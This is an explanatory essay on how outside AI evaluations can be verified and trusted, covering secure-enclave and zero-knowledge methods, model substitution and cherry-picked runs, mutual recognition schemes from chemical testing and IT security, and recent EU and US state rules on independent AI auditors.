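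A test with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on a single GPU in Google's cloud. The evaluation institute AVERI supplied unused prompts on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts on content that is harmful in Singapore's context. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and the set-up was designed to keep Google from seeing the prompts or the answers.

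The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. Both parties should be able to inspect the software in the enclave, or at least confirm that any hidden part uses only approved functions that can't send data out. The pilot didn't meet this standard because Gemini depends on Google's own code, which would have taken too much engineering work to replace. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

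An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against its users. In this case, the cloud provider was also the developer the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would separate those roles, if the developer were willing to send its weights there.

The pilot also protected secrets better than it enabled outside checking. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so a bank would still have to trust their grading, and Trask and colleagues report no scores. Even so, two organisations used real secrets that they had not been willing to exchange directly. NIST is collaborating with OpenMined on similar evaluations that protect both sides, and *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service for testing medical AI on patient data without revealing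 either the data or the model's code.

#### Attacks on the chip

Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to get around the chip's protections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, in which the attacker inserts a device between the computer's memory and its slot. The attacks work because these chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. Fixing this requires new hardware. A well-guarded data centre keeps most attackers out, but this does little to protect an evaluator who is worried about the company that runs it.

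### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret inputs. It doesn't require a trusted chip.

The developer first commits to its weights. Software then translates the model's calculation into a very large set of equations, and the developer proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The proof combines the equations into polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1) and checks them at random points, because checking every equation would take too long and reveal the weights. Random checks work because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and the random point is one of about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, a false claim has less than a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing a single check. Random masking keeps the answers to these checks from revealing the weights.

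In the example, after the developer commits to its weights, the evaluator sends it the 100 programs. The developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced each answer. The bank can check these proofs on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. But the developer has to see the programs to run the model on them, so the evaluator can't safely reuse them.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed that such proofs were possible for many types of model, but extremely slow. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, each proof took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte file, and each generated token needs its own proof. At that speed, proving the five million tokens in our test would take a single machine about 440 years, although many machines could work in parallel.

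Proofs have since become much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving how a model processes a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, some of them interpolated, and not timings of a complete proof. The method measures how well a model predicts a text that the evaluator supplies, whereas our test requires the model to write repairs, use tools and run code, and proving all of that would be much harder. For now, secure hardware is the more practical choice for testing large models.

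### What remains unproved

Even with flawless evidence that the model with the published hash scored 83 on the committed test, the bank doesn't know whether it will be using that model. The developer could have tested its best model and sold a cheaper one. Schnabl and colleagues propose also running the public service in an enclave that would refuse to load a model with a different hash and would attach an attestation to each answer. Microsoft already offers something similar, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Its service publishes the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

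South and colleagues suggest a check that takes less computation, in which customers pick some answers and demand proof that the tested model produced them. If the developer used another model for 5% of answers, 100 random challenges would have a 99.4% chance of exposing it. Both methods depend on exact records. Compressing a model changes its hash, and a new filter or system prompt can change its behaviour without changing the hash of the weights. The developer would therefore need to report every change to the deployed system, and an inspector with access to the deployment records would need to decide which changes require a new test.

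The proof also doesn't show that the test is any good. South and colleagues write that an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". Secrecy makes this worse, because outside experts can't look for faulty tasks. The evaluator could let a few independent experts read the programs in confidence and publish their verdict alongside the hash, so readers know which version the experts reviewed.

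Inadequate elicitation is also harder to notice. The signed statement can show that the harness allowed 50,000 tokens, but it can't show that the model would have repaired 95 programs with more tokens. When Anthropic's harness mishandled OpenAI's tool calls in 2025, researchers found the fault by reading conversations. If an enclave had released only a score, they might have missed it. So the developer's engineers should help the evaluator tune the harness on practice tasks that both sides can see, and the evaluator should be able to read the full logs of the final run.

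Finally, the parties may have discarded other runs. Ten enclaves can produce ten valid attestations, and the developer can publish the best one. A secret test limits this, since the developer can't run it without the evaluator, but the two could still agree to hide a bad result. To guard against that, they would need to enter each run in a public register before it starts, and a contract would have to require the evaluator to report every outcome.

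### Simpler ways to check

If the developer and the evaluator both trust a government institute, they can give it the weights and the programs and let it repeat the test. A repeat run can reveal a broken harness or an unlucky sample, while a proof only certifies what happened in the original run. But the institute must then protect a valuable model from theft. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

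The institute could instead use the developer's API under a contract that forbids the developer from storing the prompts. Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that contracts like this have long kept outside tests confidential. Such a contract doesn't rule out an accidental leak, but that risk may be acceptable for tests that the evaluator replaces often.

Releasing item-level results lets readers regrade the answers, but the test can't be reused once its items are public. The evaluator could instead use commitments, publishing a separate hash of each program together with the model's answer and score, and then revealing the contents of ten that the bank picks at random. If 20 of the 100 scores were wrong, the bank would find at least one of them about 90% of the time, and 90 programs would remain secret. The bank would still have to trust that the answers came from the model, unless an enclave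 attested to it.

Secure hardware makes the most sense when there is no institute that both sides trust, as may happen between competitors or rival governments, or when the tasks are too dangerous to share. Computing costs are no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements, code review and coordination between the parties now take the most effort, and the parties may have to repeat much of that work whenever the model's software changes.

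## Accepting another party's result in place of one's own

Even if the bank is satisfied that the model repaired 83 of the 100 programs, it still has to decide whether to run its own test before buying the model. A regulator has the same choice when a developer gives it an outside evaluator's report.

The bank can read the result without committing to anything. It can give the result some weight, for instance by testing only what the evaluator left out. Or it can accept the result and skip its own test. Under mutual recognition, several parties agree to routinely accept each other's results instead of running their own tests.

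Acceptance requires the most trust because it removes the test that might have caught the first evaluator's mistake. Whether it makes sense depends on how much a mistake would cost. In the earlier worked example, a first test cleared 830 models, of which 20 were dangerous. A second, independent test would catch 16 of the 20 and raise a false alarm on 81 harmless ones. If a test costs the bank $50,000 and a false alarm another $100,000, retesting costs about $60,000 per model and catches about one dangerous model per 52 tests. Retesting pays off only if a dangerous model would cost the bank more than about $3.1 million, so a government that fears damage in the billions should test again.

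If half the time the second test merely repeats the first one's outcome, the threshold rises to about $5.7 million. The bank therefore has less reason to retest if it would use the same benchmark and grader as the first evaluator.

### Chemical safety data

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has had a system of this kind since 1981. The system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, covers laboratory tests of whether chemicals harm health or the environment. Around 1,000 new chemicals enter the market every year, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, and without the system a manufacturer might have to repeat the same tests for each country.

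The system relies on common Test Guidelines, which describe how to run each test, and on the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which set standards for the laboratory itself. The Principles cover areas including keeping test areas free of contamination, calibrating equipment, handling animals, and recording and archiving results. Seven countries outside the OECD take part, including Argentina, Brazil and India. If a laboratory in India follows both theGuidelines and the Principles, the governments of all the OECD members and the other participating non-members must accept its data.

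Governments also monitor whether laboratories comply. The OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) describes a 1989 act that sets out how governments recognise each other's monitoring. The OECD also has each national monitoring programme evaluated on site every ten years, so that regulators abroad have some reason to believe its reports on laboratories.

Under the 1981 decision, as quoted by Concawe, a research body of the European oil industry, data "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment" and related protective uses. A government must therefore accept the data but can draw its own conclusion from them. Japan could look at the same animal study as Brazil and ban a chemical that Brazil allows.

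The OECD estimates the savings at about €309 million a year and says the system also reduces animal testing. It is unclear how much of this comes from mutual acceptance alone, because the OECD also gives the same figure for the system combined with its guidelines and other tools.

### Security certificates for IT products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer hires a licensed laboratory to examine its product, and a national certification body issues a certificate if the product passes. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the other member countries recognise that certificate.

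A Common Criteria certificate can state an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) recognise each other's certificates only up to a ceiling, even when a certificate states a higher level, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. A product that a German laboratory examined to EAL 5 may therefore count abroad as if the laboratory had stopped at EAL 2.

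The members agreed on the outline of the present limit on recognition in 2012. They wanted technical communities of government agencies, manufacturers and laboratories to write a collaborative protection profile, a shared set of security requirements, for each type of product. If a profile exists for a product type, members recognize evaluations up to the level it requires; otherwise, they recognize them only up to EAL 2.

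The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* ties recognition to what the members can achieve in common so that results are comparable and reproducible at a reasonable cost. A deep examination probably depends more on the laboratory's skill than a basic one does, so a foreign government has less reason to assume its own laboratories would have reached the same result.

All the members supported the shared profiles, but two objected to the EAL 2 limit, according to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). The testing company atsec (2012) pointed out that the standard describes EAL 2 as giving "a low to moderate level of independently assured security", which is too little for some governments. It also quoted an argument that a manufacturer may have no profile to follow because its product is new. AI evaluators would often be in this position, since the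 abilities that worry governments most tend to be recent and have no common test.

### Proficiency testing

Inspectors can check a laboratory's records and equipment, but good records don't guarantee correct measurements. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends every laboratory a portion of the same sample and compares the results with a reference value. A common score divides the difference by the combined uncertainty:

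E = (laboratory's result − reference value) / √(laboratory's uncertainty² + reference uncertainty²)

Each uncertainty is the margin the laboratory states for its result, usually at the 95% level. If E lies between −1 and 1, the result agrees with the reference value within the stated margins.

For example, suppose the reference value for lead in a water sample is 50 micrograms per litre, with a margin of 2, and a laboratory reports 55 with a margin of 3:

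E = (55 − 50) / √(3² + 2²) = 5 / 3.6 ≈ 1.4

The laboratory fails, either because it measured badly or because it claimed more precision than it has. If it had stated a margin of 5, E would have been about 0.9 and it would have passed. A laboratory can pass by admitting its measurements are imprecise, but its customers will see the wide margin and can go elsewhere if they need a more precise result.

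Accreditation bodies, which formally recognise that a laboratory is competent to do particular tests, can use these scores as evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends proficiency tests for AI evaluators too. It favours hiding some of the tests in evaluators' routine work, so that the scores reflect how they perform when they don't know someone is checking. According to the paper, neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators currently exist.

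### What carries over to AI

#### Tests and models that change

The OECD updates its guidelines as science progresses, but a chemical test can remain useful for many years. An AI test may become useless within months because new models get the top score or were trained on its questions. Governments that negotiated for two years over a common test would risk agreeing on one that no longer distinguishes between models. They could instead agree on how to choose and retire tests, and give each test an expiry date.

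Models also change after testing, whereas a chemical remains the same substance. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading companies. They want each finding to apply only to the tested version and the specified use, and evaluators to reassess it whenever the developer updates the model.

Even an unchanged model can cause new problems when people use it in ways nobody tested. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with aviation and medicine, where mandatory incident reporting and side-effect monitoring continue after approval. A regulator that accepts a foreign test result would need similar information from abroad, because the result doesn't cover what happened after release.

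#### No reference sample and few evaluators

An unchanged open-weight model running on fixed software could serve as the reference sample in a proficiency test. The joint hacking tests by government institutes came close to this when several institutes ran the same baseline on the same open models. Nobody knows the model's true success rate, so the organiser would need another reference value. The average of all participants could be used, but it is imprecise when there are few of them. If harnesses shift scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 3 evaluators has a margin of about 5.7 points from the harnesses alone, compared with 1.8 points for 30 evaluators.

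The test would still be worth running, because it would probably show that evaluators understate their margins. Suppose the reference value on a set of programs is 83% with a margin of 3 points, and an evaluator reports 74% with a margin of 5 points that accounts only for the choice of programs. E is about −1.5, so the evaluator fails. If the evaluator also allowed for the unknown effect of its harness, its margin would be about 11 points and E would be about −0.8, which would pass.

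But an evaluator that passes has shown only that it can test an old model. It might still fail to get a newer model to show its full ability.

#### Inspection in place of a second test

Under mutual recognition, a second party is less likely to find what the first one missed, which is the main benefit of sharing. The chemical system compensates with inspections and archived records, which also help inspectors notice when a laboratory has left out a result. The advice from NAAIMES and OpenAI is a start toward common test guidelines for AI, but there are no comparable inspections. Until there are, a regulator that accepts outside results could retest a random sample of them.

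Countries accept each other's chemical test data even though the industry pays for much of the testing, so payment by an interested party does not rule out mutual acceptance. It matters more that a government can inspect the laboratory and that other countries can refuse data from a laboratory that breaks the rules. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer's permission for access has no such authority behind it.

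The most promising parts to copy are the ceiling from the Common Criteria and the OECD's separation of data from conclusions. Governments could accept each other's results on tests with fixed tasks, harnesses and graders, such as whether a model refuses criminal requests in Kiswahili. They would still run their own tests of abilities such as hacking, where the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill and effort. Each government would also draw its own conclusion about the risk, because countries may reasonably disagree about how much is acceptable.

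### Rules that use outside results

#### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI developers to comply with parts of the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories test their most advanced models and have independent outside evaluators test them too. One of two exemptions from outside testing applies if the developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the additional uncertainty when judging the risk.

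The other exemption is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with a safe reference model, separately for each type of risk. The new model qualifies if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question;
- its scores on light benchmarks of general and risk-related abilities are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
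- there is no known difference between the models, and no other good reason, that would suggest a materially higher risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable outcome. In the second case, the EU's AI Office must also have received a report on the model. In either case, there must be no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. If it later loses its status as a reference model, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

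A developer would hardly ever be able to use this provision to rely on test results for a rival's closed model, because it must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes such knowledge for the developer's own models, and for others if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a more typical example, in which a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

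The provision therefore applies one model's result to another model, usually within the same company, whereas mutual recognition would have one party accept another party's result. The exemption saves work on smaller models, but it relies on light benchmarks and on differences the developer knows about, so a hidden difference in how the models behave could go undetected.

Signatories to the Code share their model reports with the AI Office. They give outside evaluators suitable access to the model, relevant information such as past test results, and enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases). They may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs or the model's answers without permission. The Code's introductory recitals mention the benefits of sharing test methods among developers, but the provisions on outside evaluation don't require developers to send each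 other results.

#### Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of the most advanced AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The annual audits begin in 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and, according to the government IT supplier Carahsoft, must not have a financial interest in the developer.

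Developers must publish their safety framework. According to Carahsoft's overview, they must publish a summary and a redacted version of each audit report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that the emergency management agency also receives regular summaries of how the developer assesses catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to both offices within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

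The audit under Illinois SB 315 examines whether the developer complied with the law and how good its internal compliance controls are, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification, but an auditor could do the audit without running a new test of the model. A developer with a weak safety framework might also pass by following it.

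#### California and Connecticut

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations. Applicants must show the agency their expertise, independence and test methods. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry in which AI auditors must register by 2029, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Under both laws, developers can still decide whether to seek an evaluation.

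Connecticut's pilot programme includes up to five such organisations. A company that passes their verification can use it as supporting evidence in a civil case, though the court would still reach its own decision.

#### The White House accord

Under the voluntary accord of September 2026, each company can agree with its outside auditor on what to share and what to make public. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation that could devalue independent verification.

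At most, these rules give an outside evaluator's result some weight. None of them requires a regulator or customer to accept that result in place of its own test.

### Independent verification organisations

The argument for designated evaluators starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers can't tell a carefully tested model from one that its maker just calls safe, they won't pay extra for either, and the careful developer can't recover its costs. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% expected companies with better responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

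A certificate lets a developer show that someone competent has checked its model without publishing weaknesses that competitors or plaintiffs could use. It also helps schools and small hospitals that can't afford their own tests.

#### Evaluator shopping

Developers may look for the evaluator most likely to pass them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, if one rating agency didn't give a bank's package of loans the top rating, the bank could try another agency. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

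Shopping for evaluators can make certificates less reliable even when every evaluator is honest. In the worked example, a test misses the dangerous trait 20% of the time. If a developer can try up to three independent evaluators and publish the first clean result, a dangerous model gets certified 49% of the time. Almost every harmless model gets certified too. A certified model then has about a 5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.4% after a single test.

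Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator and pay for each completed stage of work, regardless of the findings. Companies could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise but couldn't pick the replacement. Similar fees pay for the oversight of US auditors. The proposal would prevent companies from shopping for a favorable evaluator, but it needs legislation and a fund administrator that the companies can't influence.

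#### Capture

An evaluator can also come to think like the companies it is supposed to check. Few people are qualified to do evaluations, and some of them are developers' staff or contractors. The people in this small group know each other and often think alike about the risks. Kalkar and colleagues object that developers also set the agenda, because most current rules focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Schools and employers need to know about more ordinary failures in the products they use.

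Kalkar and her colleagues have a point, although they belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which might benefit from broader demand for evaluation. A wider remit would also leave scarce evaluators with less time for each evaluation. Kalkar's group suggests limiting mandatory evaluation to uses with serious risks. The same model might need an outside evaluation when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when staff use it to draft emails.

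#### False assurance

Customers may infer more from a certificate than the evaluator found. A certificate for version 2.1 of a model used in a classroom provides little information about version 2.2 or about the same model used in a bank. Accrediting an evaluator also does not show that its test measures the right thing.

Legal protection could make careless certificates more likely. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would shield designated evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would protect evaluators who report honest but unpopular findings, but it would also remove some of the consequences of careless work.

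Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to supply evidence and leave decisions about release or penalties to regulators, courts and customers. In each public statement, the evaluator would specify what it tested, what it left out, and the limits of its conclusion. An evaluator that lacked access could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer couldn't get a certificate by withholding unfavorable information.
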